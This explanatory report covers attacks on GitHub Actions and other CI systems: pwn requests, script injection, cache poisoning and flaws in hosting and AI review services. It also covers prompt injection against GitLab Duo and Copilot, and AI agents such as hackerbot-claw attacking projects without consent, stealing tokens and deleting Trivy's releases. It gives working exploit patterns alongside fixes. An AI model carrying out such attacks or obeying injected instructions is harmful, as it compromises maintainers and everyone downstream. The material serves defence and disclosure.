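# Automated attack and defence of code hosting and continuous integration systems

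## How code hosting and continuous integration work, and what a stranger can set off

Code hosting services store the source code of software projects. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest. Each project has a repository, which contains its files and their full history. If the repository is public, anyone with a free account can read the code and propose a change. GitHub and its competitors also offer continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds, tests and processes code whenever something happens in a repository. When someone proposes a change, a machine downloads the code, builds it and runs the project's tests, often before any person has looked at the change.

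To test a stranger's code, a project has to run it, often on the same systems that handle the passwords and keys for publishing its releases. An attacker who obtains those credentials can insert malicious code into software that other people already trust. This is called a supply chain attack. Since 2025, attackers have used language models to find and exploit weaknesses in these systems, and defenders have used these models to review changes, audit configurations and investigate alerts. Whether attackers can outpace defenders depends heavily on whose code runs and with whose permissions.

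Nearly all the public evidence comes from GitHub and its CI service, GitHub Actions. Other systems share the basic design, in which commands start automatically when new code arrives and can be given credentials. GitLab hosts code and runs CI on it, like GitHub. Jenkins is an open-source CI server that organisations install on their own machines, and CircleCI is a hosted service that connects to repositories kept elsewhere. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher adnanthekhan names Jenkins, Buildkite and Azure Pipelines alongside GitHub Actions as systems that an outsider may be able to trigger through a public repository. GitHub has many public repositories for attackers and researchers to search, so the shortage of cases elsewhere is weak evidence that other systems are safer.

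### A stranger's pull request, step by step

Suppose a programmer with no connection to a project wants to fix a bug in it. She cannot write to the project's repository, so she makes a copy she controls, called a fork, and edits the code there. So far she puts nobody else at risk. Even if she turns on CI in the fork, it runs with her permissions and has no access to the project's keys.

She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her changes into the project. It shows the maintainers (the people who look after the project) a line-by-line comparison of her version with theirs. It also includes a title, a description and the name of her branch, all of which she chose. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository.

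Opening the pull request is an event, and events start workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the commands CI runs and the events that start them. A workflow run consists of one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*). A step either runs a command directly or calls an "action", a reusable component that may come from someone else's repository.

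Each job runs on a machine called a runner. Nearly all the runners GitHub hosts are new virtual machines, so a malicious job has little chance to leave anything behind for the next one. Projects can also supply their own machines, but GitHub doesn't guarantee that these start clean. A stranger's code can take over such a runner and access whatever passes through it later.

Under the ordinary trigger, pull_request, the runner executes the stranger's code, including her tests and build script. GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge of her change into the project, so she can also rewrite the commands that CI will run. To limit what she can do, GitHub lets the run read the repository but not write to it, and withholds all of the project's secrets.

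GitHub (2021) introduced a rule that someone with write access must approve a first-time contributor's workflow runs before they start. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells that person to read the changes first and to watch especially for edits in the workflow folder. The rule is a weak security check. GitHub designed it mainly to stop strangers from wasting computing time, and by default contributors no longer need approval once they have had any change merged, even a typo fix.

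Finally, the maintainers review her change and merge it if they like it. The next workflow to run on the project, perhaps one that builds and publishes a release, then runs her code with the project's own rights. Her code did not have those rights before the merge, and most attacks on CI are ways of getting them without a maintainer's decision to merge.

### The pull_request and pull_request_target triggers

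An unprivileged run is safe, but it cannot even label a pull request. Busy projects receive proposals, bug reports and comments from strangers, and sorting these by hand takes time that maintainers would rather spend on the software. They therefore use privileged workflows to label each submission, assign it to someone, or record an official pass or fail. When GitHub (2020) added a way to start a privileged workflow after an unprivileged one finished, its example was a project that wanted to analyse test results and post them to the pull request as comments.

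For chores of this sort, GitHub provides pull_request_target, a trigger that runs a workflow with the target repository's privileges even when a stranger's pull request started it. Despite the similar name, it behaves quite differently from the ordinary pull_request trigger, as GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains in detail.

| For a pull request from a fork | pull_request | pull_request_target |
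|---|---|---|
| Where the workflow file comes from | A trial merge that includes the stranger's changes | The project's default branch |
| Code that the checkout step fetches by default | The same trial merge | The project's default branch |
| Access to the repository | Read only | Can include writing |
| Access to secrets | None | Repository and organisation secrets |
| Approval for first-time contributors | Required by default | Not required under any setting |

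By default, pull_request_target is safe because it runs only the project's own code. But some maintainers need a secret to test a stranger's code, such as a password for a private store of components, so they add a line telling the workflow to fetch that code. Fetching it is harmless, but the next step usually builds or tests it, and a build script, test command, configuration file or dependency can contain the stranger's instructions. Those instructions then run with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

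In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (2026), Fiedler and Larson, security staff at the Python Software Foundation, do not blame the maintainers who fell into this trap, because a single line separates the unsafe workflow from the safe one. GitHub has come to a similar view of where the fault lies. It changed its standard checkout action to refuse the most common forms of the pattern (GitHub, 2026), and its *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set a date for blocking the trigger in public repositories whose owners have not explicitly allowed it.

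Other triggers can also let a stranger start a workflow that can use the project's token and secrets. The issue_comment trigger, for example, starts a workflow when anyone comments on a pull request or on an issue (a bug report or feature request). Some projects use it for a bot that runs the tests when someone requests them in a comment. If the bot does not check who wrote the comment, any stranger can make it run the tests.

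### What a run can reach: the workflow token and secrets

At the start of every job, GitHub creates a credential called the workflow token, or GITHUB_TOKEN. The token is valid only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, which on GitHub's own runners is after six hours at most. Its permissions determine whether it can read code, open issues, post comments or push new code. In a newly created organisation, the token can only read code and packages by default. A workflow that applies labels or posts comments needs more than this, and anyone who can write to the repository can raise the permissions by editing the workflow file.

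Most events that a workflow causes with its own token do not start further workflows, which limits the damage a little. GitHub introduced this rule to prevent endless loops. It exempts two events meant for starting a workflow on request, so a token with enough permissions may still be able to start a release.

Fiedler and Larson describe an April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data, which had a workflow that pasted the text of comments into a shell command. This flaw allows script injection, in which a system executes text from an outsider as a command. The attacker posted a single crafted comment on a pull request, and the injected command ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to commit a malicious file and push a release tag, which marks a new version. The project's own release pipeline then published the result on PyPI, the public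 index from which Python programmers install packages, so the attacker did not have to steal a password.

Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that a project stores with GitHub for its workflows to use. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a secret can belong to an organisation, which can share it among many repositories, to a single repository, or to an "environment", typically a deployment target such as the live version of a website. Environment secrets are the best protected, because the owner can require a named reviewer to approve each job before it reads them. A workflow can read a secret only if its file explicitly includes it, but a single expression can include them all, as adnanthekhan shows. GitHub blanks out secrets in workflow logs, but it does not promise to catch every case, since a job can transform a value before printing it.

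A secret is often more useful to an attacker, because it may stay valid until somebody revokes it. A personal access token gives whoever holds it the user's own rights, which can include access to every repository that the user can change. GitHub reports that recent attacks on open-source projects focus on stealing secrets and often start by compromising a workflow. The attackers use the stolen secrets to publish malicious packages from their own machines and to break into more projects.

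### Language models on three sides

Workflow files in a public repository are public, so attackers and defenders can search the same text for the same unsafe line. Until recently, both needed either a person who understood the triggers or a scanner with fixed rules. An attacker can now use a language model to read a workflow, judge whether a stranger could abuse it, and draft a pull request to do so.

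Defenders can use the same ability on their own files. GitHub released AI Scan for repositories as a public preview on 28 October 2026. For their research, Wang and colleagues had a model read the published descriptions of 1,033 actions and identify which accept instructions for a model, which pass on a model's output, and which check who is calling them.

In an agentic workflow, a language model reads repository content and can use tools to do things like sort issues, review pull requests, edit code or run commands. Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows, from 10,792 repositories, that reuse AI-assisted actions. GitHub made its own product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, generally available on the same October day as AI Scan. These workflows give strangers a new way to attack, called prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it was meant to treat that text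 as data. A script injection has to be valid code in the right place, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence in a bug report.

### Agent-run, AI-assisted and scripted attacks

Attacks differ in how much of the work a model does. In an agent-run attack, a language model chooses and carries out the steps, whether or not a person set the goal. In an AI-assisted attack, a person or a script is in charge, and a model writes or adapts parts of the attack, such as the wording of each pull request. A scripted attack is an automated one in which nobody has found signs of a model, so the label will cover some attacks that used a model but left no trace of it.

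The easiest evidence to find is the attacking account's public description. The profile of the account hackerbot-claw, for example, described it as an autonomous agent. Such a description is weak evidence on its own. A person can write the same words for publicity or to confuse investigators, and most people who run a malicious agent have good reason not to disclose it.

An attack's speed shows that it is automated, but little else. An account that opens pull requests in dozens of repositories within minutes is not being operated by hand, but a simple script can do this as well as a more sophisticated system, and probably faster.

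How an account adapts to each target is more revealing. A script sends every project the same thing or fills in a template. If an account edits the specific build file that one project's workflow executes, tries a different technique on the next project, and changes its approach minutes after a failed run, then a person or an agent is reading the results and deciding what to do next. A skilled person could do this for one project in an afternoon, but doing it for many projects at machine speed strongly suggests an agent.

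Models sometimes make mistakes such as referring to files that do not exist, leaving placeholder text in place, or explaining malicious code in helpful comments. These mistakes suggest that a model wrote the material, but they don't show who picked the target or launched the attack. Without other evidence, they support only the label "AI-assisted". To find out who was responsible for those steps, investigators would usually need the attacker's logs or the model provider's records.

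The most successful attacks may leave the least evidence of whether a person, a script or an agent carried them out. Any of the three could have posted the single comment used to break into elementary-data. A series of failed attempts, each slightly different from the last, provides much more evidence.

### Measuring whether attackers are ahead

One of three ways to measure whether attack is outpacing defence is to compare the number of weak configurations people find with the number they close. If people find them faster than they close them, the number of open targets grows. In a small sample, Wang and colleagues reported 187 previously unknown flaws in agentic workflows and received 26 replies. When they wrote, 24 of the flaws (about 13 per cent) had been accepted or fixed. That looks bad for the defence, though some maintainers may have needed more time or made repairs without replying.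 Counting individual repairs also misses changes to the platform, which can secure many weak workflows at once.

The share of attempts that succeed is a more direct measure, but it misleads without the number of attempts. If attackers make N attempts and a share p of them succeeds, they break into N × p projects. A thousand attempts at one per cent give ten break-ins, while ten thousand at half a per cent give fifty, so defenders can halve the success rate and still face five times as many break-ins. Cheap automation mainly increases N. The figures are also hard to collect, because successes attract investigators and many failures go unrecorded.

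The last measure is the time from the first attack to containment, when the attacker has no working access left and the malicious releases are gone. This time depends heavily on which event is counted as the first attack. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, after a compromise of the security scanner Trivy had exposed an API token. Fiedler and Larson cite the security company StepSecurity, which traced the Trivy compromise to a pull_request_target workflow that attackers had exploited three weeks earlier. Counting from the malicious releases leaves out those three weeks. No workflow token lasts nearly that long, so the attackers had either stolen a longer-lived credential or kept another way in.

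## The weak points in workflow files and in the services that run them

The break-ins at elementary-data and Trivy both began with a mistake in a workflow file, and the same few mistakes recur across projects. On 1 March 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, warned that an automated campaign, run by the account hackerbot-claw, was exploiting them. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, by the foundation's technology chief (Robinson, 2026), lists privileged triggers, untrusted code from forks, unchecked text in shell commands and missing checks on who may start a workflow. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) includes many of the workflow lines that the account exploited, so the examples below come from real projects.

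A carefully written workflow file doesn't protect a project if the hosting service or a review service with access to the repository has a flaw. Researchers have found flaws in both kinds of service since 2025, some of them with a model's help.

### Running a fork's code with the project's rights

The awesome-go repository, a popular directory of software for the Go language, had a workflow that checked the quality of each pull request. Cut down to the lines that matter, it looked like this:

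```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
steps:
  - uses: actions/checkout@v6
    with:
      ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
  - run: go run ./.github/scripts/check-quality/
```

The `ref` line makes the checkout step fetch the latest commit in the stranger's pull request, and the last line runs the quality checker from that commit. The maintainers wrote the checker, but the stranger could replace it with any program by editing it in her fork.

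The step that runs the stranger's code is often harder to spot. Trivy's workflow ran it before building anything, because the step that installed Go used an action stored in the repository, and a pull request could change that action. The Python interpreter RustPython had a workflow that only formatted proposed code, but one of its steps ran a Python script from the fork. Anyone reviewing such a workflow has to check whether each step after the checkout reads a file that the stranger could have written.

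The stranger gains access to whatever the job can reach, including the workflow token and the secrets. Talbot (2026), in *Pwn request*, points out that this increasingly includes cloud accounts. Many projects now use a standard called OpenID Connect instead of storing a cloud password with GitHub. The workflow requests a signed statement of identity from GitHub, and the cloud provider exchanges it for a short-lived credential. Robinson recommends this arrangement because a stolen credential soon expires. But if the job is allowed to request the statement, any code running inside the job can request it too, and the cloud provider cannot distinguish the stranger's request from a legitimate one.

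Projects should test strangers' code under the ordinary pull_request trigger and use a second, privileged workflow for tasks such as posting the results. The second workflow must not run anything the first one produced, because the stranger's code could have written it.

Some maintainers run privileged tests on a pull request only after one of them has added a label to it. In Talbot's tests on rebuilt copies of vulnerable workflows, label checks stopped some of the attacks. But an outside contributor can push a new commit after a maintainer has reviewed the old one, so the workflow has to tie the approval to a single commit.

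### Script injection, with a worked example

An outsider can also attack a workflow that never fetches her code. Suppose a project wants to print the title of each new issue in its log:

```yaml
on: issues
jobs:
  announce:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the expression in double braces with the title, and only then passes the line to the shell, the program that interprets commands. Now someone opens an issue with the title `Broken link"; date #`. The shell receives this:

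```bash
echo "New issue: Broken link"; date #"
```

The quotation mark in the title closes the one the maintainer opened, so `echo` prints "New issue: Broken link". The semicolon then starts a new command, `date`, which prints the time. The shell ignores everything after the `#` as a comment, including the leftover quotation mark. Printing the time is harmless, but the outsider could have put any command there, and it would have run with the job's token. SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, shows with a similar line that merely assigning the text to a shell variable is no safer.

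GitHub (2023) recommends passing the text through an environment variable, a named value that the shell can look up while it runs:

```yaml
      - env:
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
        run: echo "New issue: $TITLE"
```

The line that the shell interprets is now the same whatever the title contains. The shell works out where each command begins and ends before it looks up the variable, and it doesn't look for more commands in its value. The log shows the whole title, including the punctuation, but doesn't show a time.

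A maintainer can easily undo this repair by accident. If they write `${{ env.TITLE }}` in the command instead of `$TITLE`, GitHub again pastes the text in before the shell starts, which restores the flaw. Passing the variable to a command that treats its input as code, such as `eval`, has the same effect. Some workflows also paste these expressions into JavaScript, which creates the same problem there.

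Outsiders control other fields besides titles. GitHub's *Script injections* warns about any value whose name ends in `title`, `body`, `message`, `label`, `email` or `head_ref`, among others. `head_ref` is the name of the branch behind a pull request. A branch name can contain a working command even though Git forbids spaces in it, because the shell has other ways of writing a space. Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent project pasted a branch name into an `echo` command, much as in the example above. RustPython pasted one into the command that pushed its formatting changes, in a workflow that also held a personal access token.

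File names can also contain commands, since a pull request can add a file with almost any name. A workflow in a scanner made by the monitoring company Datadog used a shell loop to process the names of changed files. Someone reviewing the contents of a file with a malicious name would find nothing wrong. After an attack, Datadog moved the names into environment variables and added a check that file paths stay inside the intended folder.

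### Commands in comments

Akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, had a workflow that raised the version number when somebody commented `/version minor` on a pull request. The workflow checked that the comment was on a pull request and contained the command, but not who had written it. It then fetched the pull request's code and ran the `version.sh` script from it. A stranger could therefore get the workflow to run their own code by rewriting the script in a fork, opening a pull request and commenting with the command.

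GitHub labels every comment with its author's relationship to the repository, in the `author_association` field. Datadog's fix limited its comment command to the repository's owner and the organisation's members. A looser check that also accepts contributors can fail, because the label "contributor" only means that the project has accepted an earlier change from that person.

Checking who wrote the comment only partly fixes Akri's problem. If a maintainer types `/version minor` on a stranger's pull request, the check passes and the workflow still runs the stranger's script. The workflow should run the project's own copy of the script and treat the pull request as data.

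### Tokens with more rights than the task needs

A flaw in a workflow does much less damage if the workflow has few permissions. The quality check at awesome-go needed only to read the code and perhaps leave a comment, but its token could write to the repository and merge pull requests, so code running in the check could change what the project published.

Many older repositories keep an earlier default that lets the token write, so it can have these rights without anyone choosing them. Talbot found that most of the exploitable repositories in a survey of security-related projects still used default permissions. The correct approach is to set permissions in the workflow file, starting with none or with read access to the code, and to add a right only for the job that needs it. Robinson also advises projects to keep workflows that test code separate from those that publish it.

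These settings apply only to the workflow token. RustPython's formatting workflow used a personal access token, which a workflow's `permissions` lines cannot restrict. Projects often use personal access tokens because changes pushed with the workflow token do not start further workflows on GitHub. To run their tests on the reformatted code, the maintainers put a much more powerful credential in a job that handles strangers' text. A token limited to one repository would reduce the damage, as would doing the formatting in a job without the credential.

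### Cache poisoning

Even a job with a read-only token and no secrets can influence a privileged one through the cache. CI systems save downloaded components and partly built files so that later runs can reuse them. An attacker who runs code in one job can save altered files under the name that a release workflow will look for. When the release workflow restores those files, it may run them with access to its secrets or build them into the product. The attacker has not changed the release workflow or any code the maintainers will review. Security researchers call this cache poisoning, and Sharma credits adnanthekhan with much of the work that drew attention to it.

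Under GitHub's long-standing rules, a run can restore caches from its own branch and from the default branch. An ordinary pull_request run saves a cache that only the same pull request can use. A pull_request_target run saves its cache to the default branch, so runs throughout the repository can restore it. Running a fork's code under this trigger is therefore unsafe even with a read-only token, because the code can tamper with a cache that other runs later restore. The remedy is to keep untrusted code out of pull_request_target runs and to build releases without restoring a cache. Building without a cache makes each release slower, but few projects publish often enough for that to matter.

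Attackers can also get in indirectly through actions written by other people. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, and whoever controls the action's repository can move that tag to different code. Robinson advises projects to name the exact commit instead.

### Why these flaws suit a language model

Most workflow files are public and short, and the dangerous combinations recur with small variations. The files also include the names of the secrets they use. RustPython's was called AUTO_COMMIT_PAT, and a reader can tell from that name what kind of credential it is and what it can do. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw's public description mentioned an index of nine classes of weakness divided into 47 patterns.

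A search for suspicious lines is easy to write but produces many false alarms. Talbot's first search flagged 90 repositories, of which 28 were safe. Some workflows, for instance, mention a stranger's commit only to group related runs and never fetch it. Ordinary software can separate real flaws from false alarms in the standard cases. Talbot wrote a second program to do this, which traced what code each workflow fetched, what guarded it and what its token could do.

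A model is more useful when the pattern is harder to recognise, because it can read several steps together. In Microsoft's workflow, an earlier step had copied the branch name into an output called `pr_head_ref`, and the vulnerable command used that output. A rule that searches for GitHub's own field names would miss the vulnerability unless it also tracked values from step to step.

An attacker also finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Anyone signed in to GitHub can read the logs of runs in a public repository. The logs list the token's permissions and show which steps ran and where they failed. When a command hidden in a branch name failed at RustPython, the log included the error message from the program that rejected the input. Sharma judged whether other attacks had worked partly by how long steps took. One step at Microsoft should have taken milliseconds but took more than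 two and a half minutes. An agent can read the same logs, correct its mistake and open another pull request with almost no effort.

### Flaws in the hosting services

The services that host code also paste users' text into commands, and a single mistake in doing so can expose every project on the service. In March 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found such a mistake at GitHub. A programmer sending new code with the `git push` command can attach short pieces of text called push options. Wiz's *Securing GitHub* explains that GitHub's servers copied this text into an internal message whose fields were separated by semicolons. The servers didn't remove semicolons from the text, so a user could end her own field and add others. If a field appeared twice, the later value replaced the earlier one.

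Downstream programs trusted the message completely. The researchers overrode three settings to make a server run a program of their choosing outside the sandbox meant to contain untrusted code. They did this first on GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers install on their own machines, then used one more setting to make it work on GitHub.com. There the commands ran under an account that could read every repository stored on the same machine, and the two machines the researchers reached listed millions of entries belonging to other users. The researchers confirmed the access using only their own accounts and did not open anyone else's code.

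Wiz had looked at GitHub Enterprise Server before making this discovery, but its programs are compiled, so Wiz could not read the source code, and working out by hand what they did took too long. This time the team connected AI tools to IDA, a program for analysing compiled software, and used them to reconstruct how GitHub's services communicate. The case suggests that withholding source code protects a service less than it used to, although Wiz gives no figures for the time saved and people chose the target.

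According to GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline*, the company fixed its own site less than two hours after the report and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Customers who ran their own servers were much slower. When Wiz published the details seven weeks after the patch came out, its data indicated that 88 per cent of those installations were still vulnerable.

An AI tool also helped find a flaw in GNU Savannah, which hosts hundreds of projects, including Bash, the most common Linux shell. rootxharsh and iamnoooob (2026), in *Securing Internet-Critical Software*, describe running a security tool made by their company, Hacktron, on the site's source code. The flaw was a script injection of the kind shown above. The standard for email addresses largely permits characters that the shell treats as instructions. Savannah accepted addresses containing these characters, and a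 page for testing a user's encryption keys then pasted the user's address into a shell command.

Any registered user could exploit this. The researchers used it to read the site's database password and made their own account an administrator with it. This let them act as any other user, so they opened the account of Bash's maintainer and confirmed that they could add a key for pushing code to Bash. They stopped before adding one. Further auditing with the tool brought the total to 26 confirmed vulnerabilities.

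The Free Software Foundation, which runs Savannah, confirmed the reports in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Patches Two-Year-Old Vulnerability Found by AI Researchers in GNU Savannah Repository*. The "two-year-old" in that headline seems to be wrong, since according to rootxharsh and iamnoooob, the foundation later traced the flaw to a release of 7 March 2026, about two months before they reported it. If that date is right, a defender's tool found the flaw fairly early.

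GitLab has had serious flaws of its own, and they too were most dangerous for organisations that run the software themselves. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone read files from a GitLab server without logging in. On 12 October GitLab released fixes for 24 more flaws, including one in its CI system with the highest possible severity score. GitLab.com was already running the corrected code (Smith, 2026, *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine*), but everyone else had to install it. Later that month, a second flaw with the same score forced them to update again (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*).

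Such flaws can go unnoticed for years. CESNET's *GitLab fixes 37 vulnerabilities* describes one that GitLab disclosed in November 2026. A user with few rights could exploit the timing of an authorisation check to access protected CI variables, GitLab's equivalent of secrets. The flaw affected versions as far back as 9.3, from 2017.

### Flaws in AI review services

Many projects now let an outside service review each pull request with a language model. CodeRabbit, one of the largest such services, asks for write access to its customers' repositories, so a flaw in the service can expose all of them at once.

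In January 2025 a researcher at Kudelski Security found such a flaw in CodeRabbit, which runs dozens of conventional code checkers on each pull request besides consulting a model. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) explains that the researcher chose Rubocop, a Ruby checker, because its configuration file can tell it to load and run extra code. CodeRabbit used whatever configuration file it found in the pull request, so when Amiet submitted one along with a small program, CodeRabbit ran the program on its production server.

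The program sent back the server's environment variables, which included the private key that CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. An attacker with that key could have read CodeRabbit customers' private code and replaced their published releases. Amiet estimated that one million repositories were exposed, but this figure came from CodeRabbit's website and probably included repositories on GitLab and elsewhere, which the GitHub key could not access. Meanwhile, CodeRabbit's model reviewed the pull request and correctly warned of a critical security risk, but the warning had no effect on what the server ran.

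CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) confirmed the flaw. The company normally ran such tools in a sandbox but had left Rubocop outside it. It switched Rubocop off within an hour of the report, replaced its credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone else had gained access. Amiet describes finding the flaw by hand, through documentation and trial runs, and does not mention using a model.

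Qodo Merge, a similar service, allowed people to change its settings in a pull request comment, and one setting decided which server it sent its GitHub token to. Qodo responded by banning a list of setting names. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes getting round the list twice, because the software that stored the settings would evaluate expressions hidden in their values. Qodo eventually switched that feature off, so that an outsider's text was treated only as text, as with the environment variable in the worked example. Months later Amiet found another way in, through configuration files that could load Python code, and obtained the same administrator key to Qodo's cloud account as before, which nobody had replaced. Qodo had fixed all the reported flaws by October 2025.

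An attacker could make GitLab's assistant, Duo, leak private code without using shell commands. To answer questions about code, Duo reads the whole page, including descriptions and comments written by strangers. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how Duo followed instructions hidden in these places, for example as white text on a white background. Duo had the same access as the person asking the question, so an attacker could use the hidden text to make it fetch that person's private code and put it in the web address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server.

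The attack worked only if someone with access to private code asked Duo about the stranger's text, which is an ordinary use of an assistant. Legit Security found the flaw through its own experiments and reported it in February 2025. It does not mention any help from a model. GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites, which closes the route through which the code leaked, even if a hidden instruction still reaches the model.

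The software that connects models to a hosting service can also have conventional flaws. In October 2026 GitLab fixed a flaw in its AI Gateway that could let a logged-in user break out of a sandbox and run commands on self-hosted systems. The flaw had a severity rating of 9.9 (Abdullahi, 2026, *GitLab Patches 9.9-Rated AI Gateway Flaw Allowing Command Execution*).

adnanthekhan found a way to make GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, add a vulnerable workflow to a project that had none. An outsider could write a reasonable feature request and wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. In the seconds before Copilot read the request, the outsider could add instructions to it, then delete the evidence afterwards. Copilot then wrote a pull_request_target workflow that gave the outsider's code access to the project's secrets. GitHub required a maintainer to approve any workflow run that Copilot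 started, but the outsider could start this one by opening a pull request. GitHub closed that route within days of the report in May 2025 and fixed the timing problem in July. A second, undisclosed flaw that adnanthekhan reported at the same time was still exploitable in December.

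## Two attacks carried out by AI agents

In two cases in 2026, AI agents attacked projects whose owners had not agreed to any test. The account hackerbot-claw attacked at least eight GitHub repositories over four days in late February and early March, and one attack ended in a full takeover. In July, Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into an open-source project during a British government test. The researchers at Wiz, Hacktron and Kudelski Security, by contrast, stopped once they had shown that a flaw was real, and then reported it.

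The hackerbot-claw agent broke into real projects, but it is unclear how much a person guided it. Mythos 5's attack failed, but investigators have a full record of what it did.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The account dates from 20 February 2026. Its profile named Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, as the software behind it, and listed cryptocurrency addresses for donations. A longer description gave its routine: load the index of 47 weaknesses in nine classes, search public repositories for them, check that a match is real, and submit an attack that proves it. Sharma also found a log of recent activity there listing five successful sessions in two days.

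Most of the attacks aimed to make the project's runner download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The entry point varied from project to project.

| Repository | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Altered program for checking pull requests | Program ran and sent the workflow token to an outside server |
| Akri | Altered version script, started by a comment | Script ran |
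| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Command in a branch name | Command probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Command in a file name | Command ran on the second attempt |
| Trivy | Altered action for installing Go | Theft of a personal access token, then a takeover |
| RustPython | Command in a branch name | Command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | Instructions aimed at an AI reviewer | Reviewer refused |
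| Datadog's datadog-agent | Instructions aimed at an AI that sorts issues | AI refused |

At awesome-go, the account needed six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed because of problems fetching the code. The fifth worked, and its checking step took more than five and a half minutes, far longer than normal. The attacker added code to send out the workflow token only in the sixth. The token gave write access to the repository until the job ended, but Sharma reports no changes made with it.

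The two attempts at RustPython were at most nine minutes apart, and the second seems to correct a mistake in the first. The vulnerable step ran only if the project's formatting tools had made changes. The first pull request made a trivial change to a shell script, which left the tools nothing to reformat, so the workflow skipped the step. The second added a blank line between two functions in a Rust file. The formatter made a change, the step ran, and the shell began to execute the command in the branch name, but an encoding error stopped it.

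In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper give a timeline, precise to the second, of the attack on their employer, Datadog. The first pull request arrived at 05:26 UTC on 27 February, and its command ran and failed 17 seconds later. The second arrived 18 minutes later, and its command succeeded. Within about two minutes, the attacker had pushed a new branch to the repository. The branch was named with robot and lobster emoji and contained one harmless commit. The attacker could do little more because Datadog's rules protected the main branch and the release tags.

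### The takeover of Trivy

Thousands of organisations run the Trivy scanner in their own CI. hackerbot-claw opened two pull requests in Trivy's repository, the first from a branch with the same emoji name and the second from a branch whose name sounded like a routine fix. The second pull request altered the action that installs Go. At 03:28 UTC on 28 February, a pull_request_target workflow ran the altered action with access to the project's secrets, and the attacker obtained a personal access token.

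Nineteen minutes later, someone used that token to push a commit to the repository without a pull request or review. The commit defaced the project's front page with a message in internet slang. The writer claimed to have revoked the token and told the maintainers they were safe.

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reported a much more destructive use of the same token. According to its disclosure, which Sharma cites, the attacker renamed the repository, made it private and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also deleted every release between versions 0.27.0 and 0.69.1. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports 178 deleted releases. The attacker then published a suspicious file in Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor on the Open VSX marketplace. Publishing there normally requires a separate credential,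 so the attacker had probably obtained more than one.

The extension was potentially the most dangerous part, because extensions run on programmers' own computers, where they can reach much more than on a short-lived runner. The deletions mainly caused disruption, since anyone whose CI downloaded Trivy from its release page could no longer get it there. Aqua said that people who used container images or package managers should not be affected. It removed the vulnerable workflow and the suspicious file, revoked the token behind the file, reopened the repository and republished the latest version. Trivy was compromised again in March.

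### How many projects it broke into

Sharma's page gives three different totals. It begins with the attacker's code running in "at least 4 out of 7" targets, then gives at least six, and ends with five out of seven compromised. Sharma updated the page during the campaign, so the totals probably date from different stages. Awesome-go, Akri, Microsoft and Datadog make four. Trivy, whose maintainers had at first taken the evidence offline, makes five. RustPython makes six, if a command that started and then failed counts as running the attacker's code.

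There is now firm evidence of break-ins at four of the six targets. Logs or later events confirmed those at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy, and Hamsen and colleagues confirmed the one at Datadog, which Sharma had rated only as likely. The break-in at Microsoft is still an inference, but there is good evidence for it. Besides the long delay in the logs, a later workflow failed because the stored branch name contained the output of the attacker's download command. InfoQ lists RustPython among five successful break-ins, which overstates the attack's success because the script never reached the runner.

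Hamsen and colleagues count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories. They took these figures from GitHub's activity log for the account, which they could still read after the account was gone. Their pull request count agrees with Sharma's page, which gives "12+" in its summary but describes exactly 16. Both issues were at datadog-agent, which Sharma's list of repositories leaves out. Adding it brings that list to eight, and the ninth repository may have received only a comment.

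These numbers do not give a useful success rate. Five of Sharma's seven targets is 71 per cent, while about six of the 16 pull requests, or 38 per cent, got the attacker's script to run. Both figures leave out the repositories that the account searched and passed over, and nobody has published how many there were. An attacker who picks projects because they have a known flaw should succeed fairly often.

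The timing is more worrying for defenders. Sharma's account and Robinson's advisory are both dated 1 March, and RustPython's workflow still had the flaw when it was attacked the next day. Sharma also credits Thierry Abaléa of Shipfox with independently confirming that several of the targeted workflows were still vulnerable after the attacks. Attackers can read public warnings too, and may well do so before a maintainer who volunteers at weekends.

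### Whether a person was steering it

Robinson calls the campaign autonomous without giving evidence. Sharma gives some, but co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against attacks like this one and benefits if they seem relentless. The activity that Hamsen and colleagues found in GitHub's log ran from a Friday to a Monday, although Sharma writes that this "wasn't a human attacker working weekends".

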